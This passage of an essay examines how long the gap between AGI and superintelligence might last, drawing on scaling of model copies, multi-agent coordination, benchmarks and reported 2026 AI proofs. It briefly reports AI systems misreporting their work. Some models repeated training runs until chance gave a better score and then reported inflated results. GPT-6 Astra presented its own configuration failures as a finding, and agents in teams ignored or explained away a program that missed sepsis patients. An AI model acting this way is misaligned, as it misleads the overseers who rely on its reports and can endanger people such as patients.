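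AI research could also speed up before AGI arrives. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI research to speed up so much that AI matches the best experts in every other field soon afterwards. This would bring AGI forward. It would also shorten the gap, because research would already be faster when the gap began. In the earlier illustration, if research were twice as fast at the start, the first doubling would take 1.5 months instead of 3, and all eight would take about 8 months instead of 17.

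## Whether many fast copies of a human-level AI amount to superintelligence

A software intelligence explosion depends on AI inventing better AI, but another route to superintelligence may skip this step. Once an AI can do an expert's job, a company with enough chips could run millions of copies of it, each faster than a person. Together they might count as superintelligent even if no single copy were smarter than a human. The catch-up slowdown would then hardly matter, because no model would have to improve. The gap between AGI and superintelligence would last only as long as it took to install the chips and organise the copies.

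### Why the number of copies could grow so quickly

Each human expert takes decades to train, but, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a company can copy an AI exactly, including whatever it has learned on the job. If one copy spends a month learning a hospital's billing system, a thousand copies can know it the next morning. Copies can also pool what they learn while they work. Because they share the same weights, developers can average the changes learned from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. Pooling has limits, because a record of what another copy did doesn't always show which actions caused the result.

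If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. For every AI that a company can run today, it could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues also consider what happens if spending on chips stops growing. The computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work would still fall about fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost around $250,000 in six years. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would fall short of superintelligence. Their main doubt is whether the supply of money, chips and energy can grow for long enough.

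MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how fast the AI population itself could grow. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in under three years, which is roughly tenfold a year. The stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year:

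10 × 2.5 = 25

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If AI and human researchers contributed equally one year, and the AI population grew 25-fold over the next, their combined effort would grow about 13-fold.

The estimate assumes that companies use every efficiency gain to run more copies of equally capable AI. They could instead run fewer, smarter copies, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think would often achieve more. The number of copies would also grow more slowly if each copy of a better model needed much more computing power.

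### How much work a million copies would do

Copies speed up only the work that they can share out. Let p be the share of a project that copies can divide evenly among themselves, and n the number of copies. *Avalon-M1* (2026) uses a standard formula, Amdahl's law, for the shortest possible time relative to a single worker:

time = (1 − p) + p/n

Suppose a tenth of the project has to happen in sequence, so the parallel share p is 0.9. Ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast. A million copies finish almost 10 times as fast, and no number of copies can exceed 10 times, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) applies the same limit to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

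Some research steps have to be done in order because later work builds on earlier results. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. A thousand agents could simultaneously test a thousand recipes for training a model, but they couldn't test improvements to the best recipe until they knew which one it was.

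Workers also get in each other's way. They duplicate effort, pursue the same promising ideas and wait for each other's decisions. A common way to model this is to say that output rises with the number of workers to some power below 1. If the power is 0.4, a million copies produce

1,000,000^0.4 = 10^2.4 ≈ 250

times as much as one copy. Unlike Amdahl's law, this rule has no ceiling, but each additional copy adds less.

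The figure of 0.4 is only an illustration. Toby Ord has estimated the power for swarms of AI agents, and Clark (2026) summarises the results in *Import AI 475*. Ten times as many agents had the same effect as three to five times as much work by one agent, so the power is between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one case, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, but they could finish in half the time.

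| Power | 10 copies do the work of | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 126 | 16,000 |

Nobody knows whether an exponent estimated from small swarms holds for a million agents. Ord had hoped to find a lower exponent, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

A million copies could match an organisation of more than 250 people, because people get in each other's way too. If the same power of 0.4 applies to human experts, 30,000 of them do the work of about 62, and a million equally able copies would produce about four times as much as those 30,000 experts. A 25-fold increase in the number of copies would multiply output by only 25^0.4 ≈ 3.6, but that is far more than human research effort grows in a year.

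### Why speed is worth more than numbers

A faster copy finishes the sequential part of a project sooner, which adding copies can't do. Suppose a project would take one worker 100 months, including 10 months of steps that have to happen in order.

| Workforce | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 copy at human speed | 100 months |
| 10 copies at human speed | 19 months |
| 1 million copies at human speed | 10 months |
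| 1 copy at 10 times human speed | 10 months |
| 10 copies at 10 times human speed | 1.9 months |
| 100 copies at 100 times human speed | 3 days |

One copy running at ten times human speed does as well as a million running at human speed, and it doesn't have to coordinate with other copies. A company can choose to some extent between faster copies and more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a company with twice as many chips could double the step-by-step reasoning each AI does instead of doubling the number of AIs.

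The table covers only thinking, so a project that consists mostly of slow experiments would gain much less. Running an AI a thousand times as fast also wouldn't let it solve problems it couldn't solve given unlimited time.

### What copies of one model all miss

Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to diversity of expertise, which lets people with different specialities solve problems together that a uniform group could not. Copies of one model can clearly work in parallel. It is an open question whether they can also have diverse expertise, since today's AI "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions.

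This matters most when a problem needs one new idea. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the idea, and the attempts are independent. A million attempts then succeed with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

and three million succeed about 95% of the time. But if something in the model's training makes it dismiss the idea, every copy will dismiss it. Models choose their words partly at random, so copies don't all give the same answer, but they have all learned from the same material.

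Developers could make the copies more diverse by training one on many lifetimes of simulated experience in chemistry and another on economics, then running thousands of each. The two groups would probably have different knowledge and somewhat different blind spots, but they would still share the original model's errors.

The copies also have to recognise the right idea when one of them has it. When good ideas are this rare, even a fairly accurate grader would accept far more bad ones than good ones. Computer-checked proof avoids this problem, which helps explain why a swarm of about 10,000 agents could succeed on Navier–Stokes, but a swarm looking for a new theory of depression would have no such check.

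Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents speeds up AI's work but does much less to help it solve harder problems. He finds that gains on harder problems often fade very quickly and may stop altogether, though he would like more experimental data. He also reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of experiments depends on the supply of chips as well as on how much thinking AI does. Naam's distinction between speed and difficulty is still important, because copies that finished ordinary research in a tenth of the time would change the world but might still be unable to solve problems that no expert can.

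### What happens when AIs work in teams

The time agents spend coordinating depends on who talks to whom. In the model from *Avalon-M1*, each link between two agents takes a fixed share of each agent's time. Suppose the share is 1%. If everyone talks to everyone, a team of 50 spends 49% of its time communicating and does the direct work of about 25 agents. A team of 101 would spend all its time communicating. If agents instead report to managers in a tree, they spend an average of only about 2% of their time communicating, however large the organisation is.

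If agents are organized in a tree with ten under each manager, a million agents need about six levels of reporting, and information can get lost at each one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AIs could work with fewer levels, since an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee. Time spent communicating also helps agents avoid duplicating work and catch mistakes.

In tests of older models, larger teams sometimes did worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose with the number of agents and then fell, while token use grew with the square of the team's size. On logical reasoning, accuracy was about 27% lower with a team of eight copies of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, than with a single copy. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise reports early gains in efficiency followed by rising coordination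 overhead.

Better ways of organising agents can remove some of these losses. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system in which programming agents resolve conflicts between their changes as soon as they arise, while each agent still has its reasoning available. On 16 software projects, the total cost rose from $199 to $429 as the researchers allowed more agents, and the final score rose roughly in proportion, at $5 to $6 per percentage point.

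The coding company Cursor had an older and a newer swarm of AI agents build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination produced similar quality at a fraction of the cost. People may not have to design this coordination themselves. Mollick (2026) had expected that people would have to carefully design how agents are organised, much like building a company, but says in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he was wrong because AI can learn to organise work too.

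These improvements make it risky to extrapolate from any fixed power such as 0.4. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasters need to know both how fast research effort grows and how fast people or AIs get better at using more of it at once. If the number of copies grows 25-fold a year but the ability to organise them improves slowly, most of the new copies will add little. Faster improvement in organisation will raise the power itself.

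Even a well-organised team can behave worse than its members. The essay *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that enthusiasts expect AI groups to reproduce the collective intelligence of human groups but forget their collective stupidity. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In its experiment, AI was asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent worked on the task, and in others a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same Claude model.

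With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The difference was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than 5 for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference, at 3 points. So a more capable model doesn't reliably make a team safer or less safe.

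On the sepsis task, most of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Instead they ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Averaged across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results on the news task less well.

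Letting the agents chat as a group and review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any agent's code, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. That brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured how teams traded safety against cost, so their results don't show that teams are less capable. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that AI organisations were more effective but less aligned than individual agents. But a team that never tests its finished product also has a capability problem. A million competent copies could make a million good parts that don't work together, so nobody can infer from tests of one copy what a collective will achieve. A simple change in who was responsible recovered most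 of what the teams had lost, which is encouraging for the collective argument.

### Whether a group can supply what each member lacks

A group can make up for many individual weaknesses. If a project is too large for one agent to keep in mind, a hundred agents can each handle a part of it. If one agent makes careless mistakes, others can catch them, provided they don't make the same ones. If nobody in the group knows enough medicine, one copy can learn it and teach the others.

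New concepts are a harder case. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a collective might become superintelligent even if the abstraction barrier keeps each AI near human level. Human history gives this some support, since people got from counting to calculus over many generations, each of which added a little and wrote it down. AI copies could do the same much faster if each had even a slight ability to form new concepts and could tell which ones were useful.

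The suggestion that many fast copies amount to superintelligence fails if Lerchner is right that computation alone can never form new concepts. A million programs exchanging messages together make up one larger program, so they could not form new concepts either. They could still be superintelligent at everything that needs only existing concepts.

### Which definitions a collective would meet

The argument that many fast copies amount to superintelligence is strongest under the strict definition, even though that definition is the hardest to meet. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, and they compare it with tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. If 30,000 copies of an expert-level AI coordinated as well as people and ran ten times as fast, they could do in one year the thinking that 30,000 experts would do in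 ten.

More copies would be an inefficient substitute for faster ones. If output grows with the number of workers raised to the power of 0.4, a tenfold increase in output takes 10^(1/0.4) ≈ 316 times as many workers, or about 9.5 million copies at human speed. A company that started with 200,000 expert-level copies and increased the number 25-fold each year would reach that total in about 14 months. If the first AIs were so slow that the company had the equivalent of only 3,000 experts, it would take about two and a half years. Neither estimate applies to projects with long sequences of steps, which only faster copies could finish in time.

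Genewein and colleagues define AGI by the median human, and a million typical adults can't replace 30,000 physicists, so the copies would first have to reach expert level. The strict definition of superintelligence also covers virtually every domain, including those where progress depends on slow experiments. The collective argument therefore makes superintelligence plausible soon after expert-level AI only in fields where copies can divide the work and check the results quickly, which is a narrower claim than "AGI at scale is superintelligence".

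Under a looser definition, superintelligence only has to clearly beat the best human expert in each field. If that means producing more good work per year, a small team of expert-level copies would do it almost immediately. If it means solving problems the expert can't solve, extra copies help only when one of them has a chance of finding the answer and the others can recognise it.

Some people reserve the word "superintelligence" for a single mind that understands things no human could. Human-level copies would not meet that definition, however many there were. They could still build such a mind by doing AI research, but how long that took would depend on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find.

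## What AI work at and beyond expert level shows so far

If there is a catch-up slowdown, AI's progress in each field should slow as it passes the best humans in that field, so the slowdown should come at different times in different fields. If AI passed the best mathematicians in 2026 and the best lawyers in 2028, its progress in mathematics should slow about two years before its progress in law. If both slowed in the same month, a shortage of chips or money would be a better explanation.

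To detect a slowdown after AI matches human experts, researchers need a measure that doesn't stop at human level, and they need to know how much effort went into each gain. Chess and Go programs kept getting much stronger after they beat the human champions. Researchers could tell because the programs can play each other, but few other fields have a measure this convenient.

### Why most benchmarks cannot show a slowdown

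Most benchmarks are sets of questions with a maximum score of 100%. As a model approaches the maximum, its score rises more slowly even if its ability grows at a constant rate. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers put models on a common scale with a standard formula from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

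1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose every question has a difficulty of 0 and a model's ability rises by one unit every six months.

| Ability | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The score rises by 46 points in the year when ability goes from −1 to 1, but by only 10 points in the year when ability goes from 2 to 4, even though ability grows by 2 in both years.

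The best models perform at or beyond expert level on several tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

Other tests treat human experts' judgements as the correct answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals and scored the models by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from chance to human level. But a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

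METR's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The scale has no maximum, but it excludes tasks that no human can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one open-ended scale, on which GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Scores have kept rising, but the index doesn't mark where the best humans would be, so we can't use it to tell whether progress changed when AI passed them.

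### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Famous unsolved problems are a better test because the best humans have tried to solve them and failed. In eleven weeks, AI solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

| Date in 2026 | Result | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours |
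| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI released it on the same day as hundreds of other results |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | An Anthropic mathematician worked with Claude |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs |
| 24 November | Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 | OpenAI found a faster method in October, then proved that no method can beat it |

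OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid to infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The result is strong evidence that AI can carry out an enormous proof quickly but, given the dispute, weaker evidence that it can find the approach by itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result in November, one that needs no outside force.

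The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP.

VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of a matrix (a square table of numbers), which is calculated like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinants of large matrices quickly. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. According to *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026), Anthropic posted its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, and credited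 it to a Claude model. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Matrix multiplication comes closest to a proper measure of progress, because people and AI have both worked on lowering the same number. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. People had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.376 by 1990, but only by another 0.004 or so over the next three decades. OpenAI's method then took it from about 2.371 to 2.25, a drop some 30 times as large. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes the second half of the result, a proof that the exponent can't go any lower. A plot of the exponent over time would now go flat, but only because no further improvement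 is possible.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers within a day. Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

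A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If his proof is correct, the AI proof is weaker evidence that AI has passed the best mathematicians, though AI would still have matched one of them on the most famous problem in the field.

### Whether mathematics slowed down

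AI reached gold-medal level in a contest for school students in 2025, refuted the Erdős conjecture in May 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis exactly six months later. Any pause near the level of the best mathematicians was too short to notice. If passing them were much harder than catching up with them, AI should have stayed near their level for a while.

These results still don't give a measured rate of improvement, because nobody has a reliable scale for the difficulty of unsolved problems. A problem's fame is a poor substitute. A famous problem may have gone unsolved because it needed a longer calculation than any person could manage, which is a smaller obstacle for AI. Companies also have more reason to announce their successes than their failures.

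A bigger gap in the evidence is that companies rarely publish how much effort went into their results. Suppose a company's AI solves two famous problems in spring and six in autumn, but the company spends ten times as much on the autumn attempts. Each result then costs more than three times as much as before. To outsiders who see only the results, progress seems to be speeding up, but it could slow sharply once spending levelled off. OpenAI's 88-hour run is one of the few cases with any published figures for effort, and one run isn't enough to establish a trend.

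Even so, the results rule out a strong version of the forecast for mathematics, because a lack of human examples did not hold AI at expert level for years, or even many months. Rising effort could be hiding a milder slowdown.

### How much of the mathematics was new

The proofs are also relevant to the abstraction barrier, and the Unique Games proof is the best evidence that AI can do more than combine known techniques on a scale no person could manage. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new. This is one expert's judgement, but she was unusually well placed to recognise a construction already in the literature.

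The matrix result also suggests originality, because many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, and an AI that followed that opinion would have been trying to prove the wrong answer. The VP ≠ VNP result is less informative about originality, because most specialists already believed the statement, and its truth alone doesn't indicate how original the argument was.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, but nobody has found it yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician,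 said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A proof this long could contain a powerful idea buried in routine calculation, or it could consist of a vast number of small steps, each familiar to experts.

People can understand some AI proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through an AI proof, from October, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. One of them called the proof's implications "staggering".

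De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends on what AI can do, whether or not people can follow it. Intelligibility would affect the gap if it determined how useful a proof was for solving the next problem. Later AIs can rely on the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true, and hundreds of papers and books already explore what follows from it. But if neither humans nor AIs can extract a reusable method from the proof's 17 million lines, it will help much less with problems that the hypothesis doesn't settle.

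All five results have versions that a computer can check, so the companies avoided the evaluation problem that affects most other research.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research is an intermediate case. A computer can often measure how well a finished method works, but it can't determine in advance which experiment is worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with eight new, open-ended tasks that resemble the work of leading AI companies. The model under test designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of real time.

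Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that matches the expert's result with half as much computing scores 2 on their scale, which has no upper limit. Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3. If an expert needed all 40 hours of computing, a model with this score would need about 17 to match the result. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did on average.

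The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Progress therefore sped up as AI caught up with the experts and passed them, whereas a catch-up effect would have slowed it down.

The models have not been ahead for long, though. At the recent pace, going from the experts' level to 2.3 times their efficiency takes

log₂(2.3) × 3 ≈ 3.6 months

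That is little more than one doubling, so a slowdown could easily have begun without showing up in the trend. The lead is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At the lower end, Opus 5.5 would be barely ahead.

In the same experiment, the models' final scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent change of pace, even though models have become much quicker at reaching the experts' results. A catch-up slowdown could explain both trends, because matching a known level would get easier while going beyond it stayed hard. The tasks may also leave little room for improvement once a method is good.

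Two other tests use results that a computer can measure, and both found rapid gains. In METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them speed up a program for training AI. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, with up to 12 hours to improve a working program for each.

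### Inventing a new training method

Models did much worse when they had to invent a method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that used a recent human paper as its standard. That paper introduced SDPO, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper, gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, and asked for a new technique that improved on an existing baseline.

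Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's gave a small one, apparently by copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye credit Sol's technique with 15% of the human paper's gain, after allowing for the extra time it took. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, then reported inflated results.

Epoch also tested newer models whose training data had probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and abandoned it after several bad results. This resembles Davidson's paradigm tax, since the models tried a new method but couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had. But a single technique is weak evidence, and the models might have had similar trouble with an equally fiddly older method.

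The results contrast with those of *TasteVal* partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models in Epoch's main test. The tasks also differ. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a fixed problem and measured how efficiently they improved their score, whereas Epoch measured whether models could devise an original technique and make it work. An AI could be better than any expert at the first task and still be poor at the second.

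### Doing a research organisation's everyday work

Epoch also tried to automate its own jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Reviewers judged the results as they would an employee's, so a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% in October. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. AI did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Before the final comparison, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

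In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in a second round in November, but no model met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better human work. That is a bad sign for plans to have AI produce and grade its own training data, because such a grader would reward the habits developers were trying to remove.

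If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. But the scale stops at an acceptable human standard that AI hasn't yet reached, so it can't measure how fast AI would improve beyond that standard.

Ethan Mollick came to a similar view after using Fable 5.2, which he calls "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). By AGI he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes its remaining weaknesses harder to describe. They are probably also harder to write tests for.

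### Whether overall progress is speeding up or flattening

Two studies from early 2026 reached different conclusions about whether the overall pace of AI progress had changed. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. METR had found that the horizon doubled every seven months. Ge and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Their curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, so on this reading the slowdown had already begun.

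A sigmoid is at half its final height when it is steepest, so the Wharton curve implies that the time horizon would never exceed twice its mid-2025 level of around two hours. The next model overshot that curve, and by late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

The sigmoid fitted the existing data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, which gives far more weight to recent models. A 10% error is 0.3 minutes on a three-minute horizon and 15 minutes on a 150-minute one. Once squared, the second error counts 2,500 times as much as the first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves are not directly comparable.

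Their second model treats an AI system's horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that developers began to train explicitly in 2024. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. If basic ability rises tenfold and levels off, and reasoning then adds another factor of ten, the total rises a hundredfold and can look like one long exponential. It flattens only when the second factor does. Ge and colleagues estimated that basic ability grew fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning would grow fastest in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible, and present their curves as a warning against confident extrapolation.

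The mathematical results of the following autumn don't look like a plateau, but they weren't measured on METR's scale. Developers may also have found the next breakthrough by then, perhaps in running large teams of agents. In that case, the model would be right that progress depends on new techniques but wrong about when they would run out.

Epoch used a stricter test in its April study. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. A curve that merely fits past data well tends to do badly in such a test.

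Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning brought a one-off jump, and progress was two to three times as fast afterward. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact growth rate remains unclear.

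Progress on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, had not sped up. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Both studies attribute the fast progress to reasoning models, but they differ on whether it will last. Neither directly tests whether progress slows after AI matches human experts, because their data come almost entirely from before AI passed the best humans in any field as broad as mathematics.

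### Why mathematics may be different

Automatic checking, the obvious explanation for AI's success in mathematics, can't be the only one. A computer also scores WeirdML, where AI progressed more slowly, and the test of new training methods, which AI mostly failed.

How much time or computing each check takes probably matters as well. If an agent can test a step of a proof in ten seconds, it can make 100 attempts in 17 minutes. If a training run takes 30 hours of computing, 100 attempts use up the whole 3,000 hours that Epoch provided. Proofs also either pass or fail, while the result of a training run varies by chance, which is how both models came to report improvements that weren't real. If this explanation is right, AI would keep advancing quickly in mathematics and in programming tasks with quick tests. Progress past the experts would be slower wherever each attempt takes a lot of time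 or computing or its result is noisy, including in some of the AI research that a software intelligence explosion would depend on.

The difference may also reflect developers' priorities, since Epoch notes that AI companies deliberately targeted mathematics and programming. If that explains most of the difference, other fields could improve just as quickly once companies focus on them, at least where companies can build good practice tasks. Epoch's real-work scores jumped between October and November, which fits this explanation, but a single jump from one company's models could have many causes.

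On most of these tests outside mathematics and some kinds of programming and AI research, AI still performs below the best experts. AI would have to match the best people in management or experimental science before a catch-up slowdown in those fields could appear in the data.

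## How long forecasters expect the gap to last

AI has passed the best humans in only a few fields, and only recently, so nobody can yet measure the whole gap. Published estimates rest on models and judgement, and they range from a few months to several decades. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how AI will progress, and partly because forecasters choose different start and end points for the gap.

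### Why subtracting dates can mislead

Most forecasters publish dates, not intervals. It is tempting to subtract the median date for AGI from the median date for superintelligence, but the answer can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| Future | AGI | Superintelligence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| B | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |

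Across the three futures, the median date is 2030 for AGI and 2035 for superintelligence, five years apart. But the median gap is one year, and none of the futures has a five-year gap. Subtracting the median dates does give the median gap if the forecaster fixes the AGI date and estimates only the superintelligence date.

In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives odds for the gap itself. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he considers two endpoints for the gap.

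| Time from AGI to… | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |

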